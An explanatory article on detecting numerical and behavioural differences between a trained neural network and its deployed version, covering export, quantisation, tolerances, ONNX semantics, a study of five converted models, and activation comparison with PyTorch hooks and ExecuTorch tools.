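# Detecting when a deployed AI model behaves differently from the model its developers trained and intended

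## What can change between a trained model and the version people use

A neural network combines an input with a large set of numbers, called weights, through layers of multiplication, addition and simple functions. Developers usually train the network in a research framework such as PyTorch, an open-source library, which sets the weights, and then save them in a file called a checkpoint. Users almost never run that checkpoint the way the developers ran it. Phones, cars and web services use different hardware and software, so a series of programs converts the model to run on them. The conversion should preserve the model's behaviour, but sometimes the behaviour changes without an error message.

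Engineers look for such changes by comparing the artifact with a reference model. The reference model is the trained model run in an implementation its developers trust. The artifact is everything a company ships or serves: the weights, the computation graph (a record of the model's operations and how data flows between them), the number format, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces a language model reads), the prompt template and the settings.

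Engineers can compare the artifact with the reference at different depths, from internal activations to final answers. An activation is a value the model computes on the way from input to output. To see activations, an engineer attaches a hook to part of the model. A hook is a function that runs whenever that part runs and can record its inputs and outputs. Logits are the raw scores the model gives each possible class or next token at the end of its computation, before software turns them into probabilities. An input is called a flip if the artifact and the reference give it different top-scoring answers.

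### The training gap and the deployment gap

Training may produce weights that don't behave as the developers intended (the training gap). Deployment may then produce a model that behaves differently from the same weights in the reference implementation (the deployment gap). A user who gets a bad answer cannot tell which gap caused it.

Comparing a deployed model with the reference model measures only what changed in deployment. Both run the same weights, or weights derived from them, so the comparison misses flaws from training that they share. For example, if training left a model too eager to agree with its users, a flawless conversion will be equally eager. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) note in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that, in general, comparing implementations exposes a fault only if at least one of them gives a different output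 from the rest.

Not every mismatch after conversion is a fault, because the reference is sometimes less accurate than the converted version. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a routine in Liger-Kernel, a library of GPU code, that was more accurate than the Hugging Face implementation it replaced. The maintainers still changed it, in a revision that concerned matching the reference's rounding. Whether that change counts as a repair depends on whether the goal is accuracy or consistency with the reference.

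### From checkpoint to user

After a language model is trained, the first step is export, in which a program writes the model into a file format, such as ONNX or GGUF, that carries it from one piece of software to another. Export can go wrong in many ways. For example, the checkpoint's own code may accept inputs of any length, while software for small devices generally works better with fixed shapes. Export can also appear to succeed but produce a file that will not run. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) followed the documented recipes of four conversion tools and encountered this problem twice. In one case, ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other devices, exported a compressed image model without an error, but its runtime could not load the file.

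Conversion rewrites the graph using operations that the target supports, and this can change the order of the data. An image, for example, is a block of numbers with axes for height, width and colour, and different systems expect the axes in different orders. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on deploying models with Qualcomm's software, lists this among the standard difficulties, because when the converter changes the layout, the code that prepares the inputs and reads the outputs stops working. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 132 bugs at the conversion stage in software that runs language models. Of these, 22 produced a wrong model file, 8 of them without warning. In one of these, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, was given a broken input file and still wrote out a model.

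Quantisation means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A common method replaces each number with an 8-bit integer code plus a shared scale. Subtracting an offset from the code and multiplying by the scale gives roughly the original number, so the code can't be interpreted without the scale. LiteRT, Google's runtime for phones, can return its outputs as such codes, and Rane points out that a program that reads them as ordinary numbers skips this conversion. With a scale of 0.1 and no offset, it would read a score of 3.7 as 37.

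Quantisation can also subtly change a model's answers without any bug. The tool chooses its scales by running the model on a sample of inputs, called the calibration set. Rane quantised the image classifier ResNet-50 twice with the same recipe but different calibration sets of 256 images, and the two builds gave different top answers on 3.44% of the test images.

A compiler then turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip, with defaults that favour speed. By default, NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, permits a format called TF32, in which the chip reads only the first 10 of the 23 bits that single precision stores for each number's fraction. Rane's default build changed 9 of 7,854 decisions by MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, and a build with TF32 switched off changed none. The behaviour is documented, but a developer who thinks of the build as "32-bit" has no particular reason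 to look it up.

The inference engine is the software that runs the model. It tokenizes text, manages memory and handles many requests at once, and any of these jobs can fail even when the weights are intact. In vLLM, a widely used engine for servers, a faulty implementation of rotary position encoding (the calculation that marks each token's position in the text) made the output differ from the original model's. Liu and colleagues also record a llama.cpp tokenizer that split strings such as "china" incorrectly, and a TensorRT-LLM case in which a model converted at one precision produced wrong tokens when run on an engine set to another.

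The engine picks each new token by turning the logits into probabilities and sampling from them. Sampling settings include temperature, which controls how often the engine picks a token other than the top-scoring one. Some samplers also keep a running value that they adjust as the text grows. In llama.cpp, parallel workers shared that variable by mistake, so their states interfered with each other, and inspecting the weights or the logits would not have revealed the bug.

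The prompt template sits above the engine and joins the system's instructions, the user's message and any markers into the text the model receives. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, observe that a template contains assumptions about the format of the model's output, and that no dependency file records these assumptions. If a provider updates the model and the format of its answers changes slightly, the programs that read those answers break, even though no version number has changed on the customer's side.

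The last things that can change are the product settings, which determine which model version handles a request, which documents the system retrieves and which filters check the answer. A filter may block an answer, rewrite it or force a retry, so a stricter filter can remove good responses. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a team that changes a document index, a filter and a system prompt within the same two weeks. Answers get worse, but the dashboards, which track speed and error rates, show no problem, and nobody can tell which change caused the decline.

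Liu and colleagues examined 929 engine bugs reported up to December 2024. Crashes made up 65% of symptoms, unexpected outputs 13% and silent errors 1%. The 1% figure may understate how often such faults stay hidden, because the bugs come from public issue trackers, and people report what they notice.

### Why correct implementations disagree

Even without these errors, the artifact and the reference will usually produce slightly different numbers, because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53.

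*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose true value is 1. Single precision stores 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even integers, and the next one is 16,777,218. Adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which is exactly halfway between the two. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last stored digit is zero, which is 16,777,216, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision can represent 16,777,217 exactly, so the answer is 1.

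The order of operations can also change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision, the same problem starts at 2⁵³. It starts much earlier in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for the weights and activations of current models. This format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0.

A network layer adds up thousands of products, and a GPU splits the sum among many parallel workers. The order in which it combines their partial sums depends on the chip, the library and how many requests it processes together, and a different order can change the result slightly because of rounding. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) does not guarantee bit-identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. An item processed in a batch may also give a different result from the same item processed alone,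 which is one reason a hosted language model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Szász and colleagues treat the trained network and the deployed one as different mathematical objects.

### What a tolerance lets through

A test for exact equality would therefore reject correct artifacts all the time. Tests usually accept an output *o* against a reference value *r* when

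|*o* − *r*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*r*|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. PyTorch sets atol to 0.00001 by default for the common formats, with an rtol of 0.0000013 for single precision and 0.016 for bfloat16. For a reference value of 2, that allows a difference of about 0.000013 in single precision and 0.032 in bfloat16.

Bugs can pass a test if its tolerance is too wide. One vLLM test set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5, so when the reference value was 1, it accepted anything from 0 to 2. Shi recounts that this test missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs whenever certain sequences began partway through a block of data. The test also compared only one slice of the output. The fix lowered the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

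If a test's tolerance is too narrow, it rejects correct code. Shi found that PyTorch's default tolerances reject 24% of correct runs of Liger's routines, often because the low-precision reference is less accurate than the code being tested. In one case, a double-precision calculation gave about 0.00146491. The routine's 16-bit result was 0.00146484 and the bfloat16 reference was 0.0018158, so the test rejected the routine's result even though the error was in the reference.

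Summation order alone can use up a tight allowance. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) estimates the rounding error of a sum of a million single-precision terms at about 0.00012, above the tolerance of 0.0001 that the KernelBench benchmark applies by default. (The paper gives the rounding unit as 2⁻²⁴ but calculates with 2⁻²³. The correct constant halves the estimate, which is still uncomfortably close to the limit.)

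For some components, no single tolerance accepts correct outputs and also catches every bug. *MKEvolve* (2026) planted five bugs in an attention block, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, running in bfloat16. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, and 0.01 missed two of the bugs. The error in correct code depends on the input. When large terms nearly cancel, as in the 2²⁴ example, the rounding error can be much larger than the result. For one normalisation routine, Shi found that correct code needs a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on awkward ones, so a tolerance that covers both is twenty times looser than the ordinary inputs need.

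Engineers seem to loosen test tolerances more often than they tighten them. Shi estimates from the histories of 11 open-source libraries that they did so about 2.5 times as often. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) instead derived tolerances from the errors of known-correct code. These were a median of 100 to 200 times tighter than the hand-picked ones and caught more of the planted bugs, but they also raised 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs.

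Shi's remedy is to calculate a separate tolerance for each output from the actual input and the rounding steps involved. On one GPU, this method caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. This was Shi's own evaluation and covered single routines rather than whole models, and the method's guarantee depends on assumptions about how the hardware rounds. Still, the result suggests that many of the faults fixed tolerances miss could be caught. It also matters whether a tolerance applies to inputs or outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows a tolerance of 0.0001 on a network's outputs and none on its inputs.

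### The same file and the same behaviour

Checking a model file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, takes less work than testing the model's behavior. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the published one, the file is, for practical purposes, bit-for-bit identical to the original. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued it. Neither check establishes how the model will behave once other software runs it.

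Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ONNX file, an 8-bit ResNet-50 with its scales stored inside, on different processors. Two processors that used the same integer kernel (the low-level routine that does the arithmetic) agreed on the top answer for all 1,000 images. Pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. The kernels compute the 8-bit sums exactly but differ in how they then rescale and round the results. In single precision, every pair agreed on all 1,000 images. Shin tested one unit of each device, so the exact counts may not carry over to other hardware.

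In a worse case, Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator discarded the scales in an externally quantised ResNet-50 file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The file compiled and ran without an error. The same file scored 75.3% on an ordinary PC processor. A hash check would have passed on both machines because the file was identical.

Comparing files byte by byte also fails in the other direction, because files with completely different bytes can behave alike. Rane made 34 conversions of five models for several runtimes, all in strict single precision. The logits moved by up to 0.0045, but no decision changed on 7,854 images or, for the text model, 1,938 sentences. For similar images, this puts the true rate of changed decisions below 0.04% with 95% confidence. It does not show that the models agree on every possible input.

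A customer who downloads a model can use its hash to confirm which file they received, but has to run the file on their own machine, with their own compiler and settings, to find out how it behaves there. A customer of a hosted model usually has no file to hash and can compare only outputs.

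## Five models converted for phones and servers

Teams that convert a model for a phone or a server usually test the converted model on labelled examples and ship it if its accuracy is close to the original's. In a preprint dated November 2026, Rane, an independent researcher, measured how many individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same. Rane converted five public models with four tools, following the tools' documented procedures, and compared each answer with the original model's.

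This is a single-author preprint. Rane ran the phone software on ordinary PC processors, whose routines may round differently from a phone's, and discloses that an AI assistant helped write the code and the text. In the study's favour, Rane preregistered three claims, the thresholds for judging them and the list of builds before the main runs, and reports that one of the claims failed.

### Setting up the comparison

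Four of the models classify images. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0 are small networks meant for phones, ResNet-50 is a larger network, and DeiT-tiny is a transformer, the design behind most language models. The fifth model, DistilBERT, classifies sentences as positive or negative. The 7,854 test images came from 20 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, but the models still chose among all 1,000. The 1,938 test sentences came from film reviews.

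The tools were ExecuTorch and LiteRT for phones, TensorRT for NVIDIA chips, and ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running ONNX files. Rane used each tool's documented settings without tuning. The reference was the original PyTorch model, run in single precision on a processor, one input at a time.

Preparing inputs differently for each runtime can cause flips even if the conversion was perfect. For example, two runtimes might resize an image slightly differently. Rane therefore prepared every input once and gave all the runtimes exactly the same numbers.

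Rane next measured the noise floor, the amount of difference between two correct runs of the same model. Running the reference twice gave identical logits. Rane then changed the batch size from 1 to 32, limited the processor to one thread, installed a newer version of PyTorch and moved the model to a GPU. None of these changes altered any of the five models' answers. Because the noise floor was zero, Rane could attribute any flipped answer in a converted build to the conversion.

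### The 32-bit builds

The 34 strict single-precision conversions changed no answers because they barely changed the logits. If a conversion moves each logit by at most δ, the top answer can change only when the gap between the two highest logits is 2δ or less. The largest difference Rane saw was 0.0045, so an answer could have changed only if the top two logits were within 0.009 of each other. Two answers that close would have nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.3000 and 0.2973.

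TensorRT's default build is less strict because it permits the shortened TF32 format. It changed nine answers from MobileNetV3, five from DeiT, three from EfficientNet and one from ResNet-50. TensorRT's 16-bit build changed between 10 and 26 answers on each image model, and 26 of 7,854 is only 0.33%. Neither build changed any answers on the sentences.

### Accuracy and flips in the 8-bit builds

Quantising to 8 bits damaged MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet so badly that any accuracy test would show it. The accuracy losses ranged from 2.57 percentage points for MobileNetV3 in ExecuTorch to 84.25 points for EfficientNet in TensorRT. The choice of tool mattered a great deal, since TensorRT changed 98% of EfficientNet's answers and ExecuTorch changed 17% with the same weights.

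ResNet-50 and DeiT held up much better:

| Model | Tool | Answers changed | Accuracy change (points) | Disagreement between builds from two calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| DeiT | ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |
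| DeiT | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |

DeiT has only two rows because bugs in ExecuTorch and TensorRT prevented the other two builds from running.

Rane counts accuracy as kept if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within one percentage point of zero. Four builds met this standard, and they flipped between 2.42% and 4.07% of answers. This confirmed the first preregistered claim, that at least half of such builds would flip more than 1% of answers.

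The definition is stricter than the check many teams would use. ONNX Runtime's DeiT build lost 0.80 points, but its confidence interval extends to a loss of 1.31, so Rane excluded it. A team that looked only at the measured loss and allowed one point would have shipped it, even though almost a tenth of its answers had changed.

The ResNet-50 build from ONNX Runtime changed about 320 of the 7,854 answers, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. In 114 cases a right answer became wrong, and in 102 a wrong answer became right, for a net loss of 12 correct answers. The remaining 104 or so changed from one wrong class to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

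Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. In Rane's example, PyTorch labels a photograph a golden retriever with probability 0.14, against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel. LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet-50 labels it a cocker spaniel, by 0.16 to 0.12. Rane chose this image as the median of 74 similar swaps. The original model was close to guessing, so the change matters little in an app that sorts holiday photos. It is more serious if someone has checked the original model's answers case by case, because a few per cent of those checks no longer apply to the version in use.

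The sentiment model changed less. ExecuTorch's 8-bit build changed the answers for 5 of the 1,938 sentences and LiteRT's changed 13, both without reducing accuracy. These builds calculate the scales for activations while the model runs. ONNX Runtime's alternative method, which fixes those scales in advance from calibration data, changed 47% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 38 points.

### Drawing the calibration data again

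Rane made every 8-bit build of an image model twice, including the ResNet-50 build, using two calibration sets with no images in common. The last column of the table shows how often the two builds in each pair disagreed, which was about as often as either disagreed with the original.

An engineer who reruns a build script with a new calibration sample can therefore change a few per cent of a model's answers without changing the original model or the tool. Keeping the calibration set under version control with the weights would prevent this. Two samples are enough to reveal the variation but too few to average it out, so the difference in the table between ExecuTorch's 2.48% and LiteRT's 2.42% on ResNet-50 is no reason to prefer either tool.

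### Which inputs flip

Most flips in the working builds happened on images where the original model gave its top two answers nearly equal probabilities. Rane measured this with the margin, which is the probability of the top answer minus the probability of the second. For ResNet-50, a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 90 to 97% of the time, depending on the build. This would be 50% if margin were unrelated to flipping. For LiteRT's DeiT build, 84% of the flips were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

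Different tools also tended to flip the same images. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which use similar low-level routines, both flipped about 150 of the same images on ResNet-50. If their flips had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about five.

Rane's second preregistered claim was that both patterns would hold for every 8-bit image build. This required the margin to pick out the flipped image at least 85% of the time, and any two tools to share flips at least three times as often as chance predicts. The claim failed on MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, where the margin picked out the flipped image as little as 63% of the time and some pairs of tools shared no more flips than chance predicts.

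The part about shared flips could not have succeeded on those networks. If a build flips a fraction *p* of all inputs, its flips can overlap with another build's at most 1/*p* times as much as chance predicts. TensorRT's EfficientNet flipped 98% of inputs, so its overlap could be at most 1.02 times the chance level.

Rane concludes that the margin shows which decisions will flip in a working 8-bit build, but not in a broken one. This makes sense because a small disturbance can overturn only close decisions, while a large one can overturn almost any decision. But Rane narrowed the claim after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on other models.

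Earlier work gives it some support. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared eight networks with versions compressed by TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML. They also found that disagreements cluster where the top two probabilities are close, and that the margin between those probabilities predicted disagreements better than the other uncertainty measures they tried. The margin worked very well in some settings and poorly in others, with scores from 0.63 to 0.97 on the same scale.

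### Two hundred difficult inputs

If flips are concentrated among close decisions, a tester can check those first. Rane set aside 2,000 training inputs for each type of data, ran the original model on them and kept the 200 with the smallest margins as a probe set. Rane chose the probe set before any conversion, so the choice could not depend on how a particular tool behaves. The test flags a converted build if any of the 200 answers changes. It needs no labels because it compares the build's answers with the original model's.

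The probe set flagged all 40 image builds and all 6 text builds that flipped at least 0.5% of the main test inputs. It flagged none of the 35 single-precision builds that had flipped no inputs. Its ranking of the image builds by flip rate almost matched the ranking from the full set of 7,854 images (rank correlation 0.988). This confirmed Rane's third claim.

The test catches between 91% and 100% of bad image builds (95% confidence interval). For text, with only six builds, the lower bound is 54%. These ranges may be too narrow, because the 40 image builds come from four models and a handful of tools and so are hardly independent of one another.

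Randomly chosen inputs did nearly as well as the difficult ones on images. Sets of 200 random inputs caught 38 of the 40 bad image builds and 4 of the 6 bad text builds. If a build flips 2.42% of inputs, a random set of 200 will contain at least one flip more than 99% of the time. If it flips 0.5%, that chance drops to 63%. The difficult inputs should therefore help most with builds that flip very little, and Rane had few of those. The difficult inputs also give a much stronger signal. LiteRT's ResNet-50 flipped 51 of the 200 difficult images and 10 of the 200 random ones.

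The test can miss faults unrelated to close decisions, such as a bug that appears only with long inputs. The inputs people send after release may also differ from the training data that supplied the probes. When Hu and colleagues altered test images, for example by adding noise or rotating them, the rate of disagreement rose by up to 5.28%.

A flagged build still has to be repaired. Hu and colleagues tried retraining the original model on the inputs that caused disagreements, but new disagreements replaced the old ones. Rane expects that more calibration data, or leaving some layers unquantised, would reduce flips. In an exploratory test on ONNX Runtime's 8-bit image builds, Rane left one type of operation at a time unquantised. This repaired at most 61% of a model's flips, when addition was left unquantised in ResNet-50. A fresh calibration set alone repaired 41% of that model's flips. To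 choose which layers to leave unquantised, developers have to find the ones at fault by examining the activations.

### What an ONNX file fixes

ONNX Runtime and TensorRT both started from ONNX files. ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open standard.

The ONNX specification describes the file as a graph of nodes. Each node specifies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, along with its inputs, outputs and constant settings. Each node comes after the nodes whose results it needs. The file also holds the weights and the types of the model's inputs and outputs. It records which version of the operator definitions it uses, and a runtime that doesn't support all of those operators must reject the model.

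Large weights may be stored in a separate file. The main file can record a hash of that file, but the standard doesn't require it. Someone who checks only the main file's hash may therefore have verified the graph but not the weights.

The standard leaves the method of calculation to the runtime. A runtime may interpret the graph node by node, translate all of it into code or build it into hardware. It may also rearrange the graph in memory and use its own faster routines. This freedom makes ONNX useful across many devices, but it also explains how Shin's single 8-bit file could give different answers on different processors. TensorRT's lower-precision TF32 arithmetic likewise comes from the build settings, not the file.

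ONNX comes with a checker that tests whether a file follows the specification. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model doesn't run the checker, so users have to call it themselves. A file can follow the specification and still describe a different calculation from the one in the checkpoint, and someone has to run both models to find that out.

### PyTorch's export check

PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025) documents a function, `verify`, that exports a model to ONNX, runs both versions on the same inputs and raises an error if their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. PyTorch has discouraged its use since version 2.7 and now recommends exporting with `dynamo=True`, which returns an `ONNXProgram` object, and testing that object.

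The newer function for the test is `verify_onnx_program`. For each output, it reports the largest absolute and relative differences, a histogram of the differences and the number format in the original and converted models. The developer has to decide which differences are acceptable. A setting that is off by default also compares values inside the model, but this takes longer.

The new function takes its expected values from an ExportedProgram, PyTorch's recorded version of the model, not from the original Python code. If the recording step introduced an error, both sides of the comparison will contain it, and the test will pass.

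Another limit is that the check covers only the ONNX file exported from PyTorch. In the builds Rane tested, the flips came later, from quantisation and from TensorRT's default arithmetic. A developer could pass the export check and still ship the ResNet-50 build with 320 changed answers.

Small numerical differences can also change what a system reports. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) describes an object detector whose outputs agreed to within 0.00001 on different hardware. The software still ordered the candidate objects differently, and this changed which ones it finally reported.

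### When the converter writes the wrong model

None of Rane's single-precision conversions computed the wrong thing, but converters have made such errors before. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023), presented at a software-testing conference in 2024, examined 200 resolved bug reports, half about the converter from PyTorch to ONNX and half about the one from TensorFlow, Google's framework. In 112 reports the converter crashed. In 65, about a third, it produced a valid model that behaved incorrectly.

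Nearly three quarters of the 200 faults arose while the converter was replacing the framework's operations with ONNX operators. Errors can occur wherever the two sets don't match one to one. For example, PyTorch's `max` can return both the largest value in a row and its position, but ONNX needs two operators to do the same. The most common cause of incorrect models was a mistake about types, such as the number format of a piece of data.

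The third is a share of reported bugs, not of all conversions. To estimate how often conversion goes wrong in practice, Jajal and colleagues used both tools to convert 1,761 real models and 3,544 that a program had generated to test unusual combinations of operators. About 1% of the real models and 9% of the generated ones gave different outputs after conversion.

Some of those differences may have been harmless. The study counted any difference of 0.0000001 or more, and single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00000012 apart. For outputs of that size or larger, even the smallest possible rounding difference was counted.

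The artificial models were still useful for linking faults to sequences of operators. Of the 320 artificial models with different outputs, 312 contained a sequence that never appeared in a correct one. The converters' own test suites included very few of the sequences found in the faulty models. Individual operators didn't explain the failures, since the faulty and correct models used almost the same ones. Jajal and colleagues had first suspected updates to ONNX, which had gone through 18 versions of its operator definitions, but larger updates were not followed by many more bug reports.

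This fits Rane's finding of zero flips in single precision. The five models are popular and conventional, the type that converter developers test. A team with an unusual design has less reason to expect the same result. The bug reports date from January 2023 or earlier, and PyTorch has since introduced a new export method, so the proportions may be different now.

### A stricter version of ONNX for aircraft

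Aircraft makers need more certainty than this. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the main implementation requirement in ARP 6983, a draft aviation standard for machine learning, is that the trained model keeps its meaning on the final hardware. To show that it does, an engineer needs an unambiguous description of the model.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, examine how far ONNX provides one. The authors work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and they divide a complete description into four levels:

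- the mathematics of each operator
- the number formats, including what happens when a result doesn't fit
- the order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential
- the hardware's handling of each step, including rounding

They find that ONNX more or less covers the first level, although some operators lack critical details. It doesn't reach the second, because it records number formats but not what should happen when a result falls outside their range. For example, an 8-bit integer can hold values up to 127, but ONNX doesn't specify what a runtime should return for 127 + 1.

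A working group called SONNX, led by Airbus and the Toulouse research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, is trying to tighten the standard. According to *Proposition stage IRT* (IRT Saint Exupéry, 2025), the group wants to make ONNX models understandable and reliable enough for critical systems. Critical Software, an engineering company in the group, says it aims to remove ambiguity, give operators and graphs exact formal definitions, and make it possible to trace an implementation back to its model. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) describes the result as a safety-related profile, a stricter way of using ONNX that stays compatible with the existing standard.

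Better definitions won't make every processor round the same way, so engineers still need to decide how much difference to allow. Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the model's requirements. One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55 and the designers allowed 1.0, so deployment can add about 0.44. The researchers repeated this calculation for seven other measures of performance, and the strictest left only 0.008.

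They then compared nine builds with the original on 4,288 samples. Generated code on an embedded processor differed by at most 0.0000007, far inside the limit. A 16-bit floating-point version also passed, differing by up to 0.003, but a bfloat16 version failed, differing by up to 0.02. They tested only these samples and left a proof for all inputs to future work.

For a model that estimates a number, this tolerance is more principled than the hand-picked ones in most test suites. For a classifier, the measure they protect is accuracy. Under their definition, ONNX Runtime's 8-bit ResNet-50 would keep the model's meaning as long as the designers could accept a 0.15-point loss in accuracy, regardless of which 320 answers had changed.

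## Comparing activations layer by layer in PyTorch and ExecuTorch

Comparing final outputs can reveal that a conversion went wrong, but not which operation caused the error. In *Onnx export using Torch gives wrong results*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user describes exporting the image classifier ResNet-18 to ONNX. For the same four image tiles, the original model gave logits of −3.07, −2.84, −7.63 and −6.50, and the ONNX version gave −2.98, −3.25, −2.22 and −2.03. The user checked the pixel values, wondered whether the GPU was the cause, and suspected a version mismatch. Changing several export settings at once seemed to fix the problem, but nobody in the thread identified which operation had gone wrong.

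To narrow down where a discrepancy begins, an engineer can run the PyTorch and ExecuTorch versions on the same input, record the output of every layer, and find the first layer where the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain.

### Recording activations with a hook

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. A module may be a single layer or a block of several, and its `forward` function computes its output. An engineer can use `register_forward_hook` to attach a function, called a hook, to a module. Each time the module finishes running `forward`, PyTorch calls the hook with the module, its inputs and its output. By default, the inputs exclude arguments passed by name, but the `with_kwargs` setting includes them, according to PyTorch's description of the function, reproduced in the documentation for Deepchecks' testing library.

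A related function, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, attaches one hook to every PyTorch module at once. It is intended only for debugging and profiling, and it returns a handle for removing the hook. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the module's output, so a hook meant only for recording should return nothing.

To compare an activation in two versions of a model, the engineer picks a module, attaches a hook that copies the module's output to a file, runs both versions on the same input and compares the files. The hook should copy the output because a later operation may overwrite the original in memory.

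Comparing activations layer by layer is easy when both versions have the same modules, but inference engines often reorganise them. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the source of silent errors in two engines, vLLM and SGLang, by comparing them with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers computes an attention layer's queries, keys and values in three separate modules, while vLLM typically computes all three in one. In one example, the Transformers modules output 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers per token and the vLLM module outputs 2,048, so the three Transformers outputs have to be joined end to end before they can be compared with vLLM's. Modules with the same name can also do different things. RotaryEmbedding calculates the rotation for each position in Transformers, but applies it in vLLM.

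### The ExecuTorch tutorial

A model on a phone no longer consists of PyTorch modules, so engineers can't attach hooks to it. ExecuTorch has its own recording tools instead. PyTorch's *Using the ExecuTorch Developer Tools for Numerical Debugging* demonstrates them on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier. The tutorial converts the model for XNNPACK, a library of fast routines for CPUs. ExecuTorch passes whole groups of operations to XNNPACK and calls such a library a "delegate".

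The engineer first exports the model with `generate_etrecord=True`. ExecuTorch then saves a second file, the ETRecord, which PyTorch's documentation likens to a program built with debug symbols. According to PyTorch's *ETRecord*, the file holds the model's graph at several stages of conversion, the final program, and a map of debug handles, which are numbers that identify operators in the graph. The engineer also stores sample inputs in the file.

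Next, the engineer runs the converted program on the same inputs with recording switched on. This produces a log of the operations, called an ETDump, and a buffer containing their intermediate results. The tutorial reserves a 1 GB buffer for a single image. If the buffer is too small, some results may be cut off.

The engineer then compares the final outputs of the converted program and the original PyTorch model. The tutorial allows an absolute difference of 0.00001 plus a relative difference of 0.001. It recommends this check first because the engineer may not need to look further if the outputs match.

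If they don't match, the engineer calls `calculate_numeric_gap`, a function of the Inspector, ExecuTorch's analysis tool. PyTorch's *Source code for executorch.devtools.inspector._inspector* shows that the Inspector runs a reference graph on the stored inputs, captures the intermediate results and uses the debug handles to match them with results from the converted program. In the tutorial, the first call to XNNPACK covers six operators, including a convolution and an addition, with handles 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the Inspector gives the whole group one row and one gap. Each row lists the original operators, the runtime operators, both results, the gap between them and the lines of source code that defined the operators.

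The largest difference in the tutorial is a mean squared error of about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or a typical error of 0.000006. No row exceeds the tutorial's threshold of 0.0001, but that threshold applies to the squared error, so it allows a typical error of up to 0.01. The tutorial also uses only one input, which consists of random numbers rather than a photograph.

The final check uses the original Python model as its reference, but the Inspector uses a graph saved during export. According to PyTorch's *Inspector APIs*, this is normally the first exported graph, but the Inspector falls back to a later, partly converted one if it can't trace the operators back to the first. As with PyTorch's ONNX check, any error introduced before the reference graph was saved will be on both sides of the comparison. If the final outputs differ but every row of the Inspector's results shows only a tiny gap, the export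 is a likely cause.

### Four measures of error

Suppose a layer produces *n* values, *r*ᵢ in the reference and *d*ᵢ in the deployed version. The usual measures are:

- largest absolute error: max |*d*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|
- mean squared error: (1/*n*) Σ(*d*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²
- cosine similarity: Σ*d*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (√Σ*d*ᵢ² × √Σ*r*ᵢ²)
- signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels: 10 log₁₀(Σ*r*ᵢ² / Σ(*d*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²)

The largest absolute error is the same whether one value is off by that amount or all of them are, so it can miss a small shift across a whole layer. The mean squared error can miss a large error in a single value. If one value in a million is wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.00000025, which is below the 0.000001 that the tutorial calls typically acceptable.

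Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of how large the numbers are. If the reference gives 1, 2, 3 and the deployed version gives 2, 4, 6, the cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, but the signal-to-noise ratio is 0 decibels because the error is as large as the signal.

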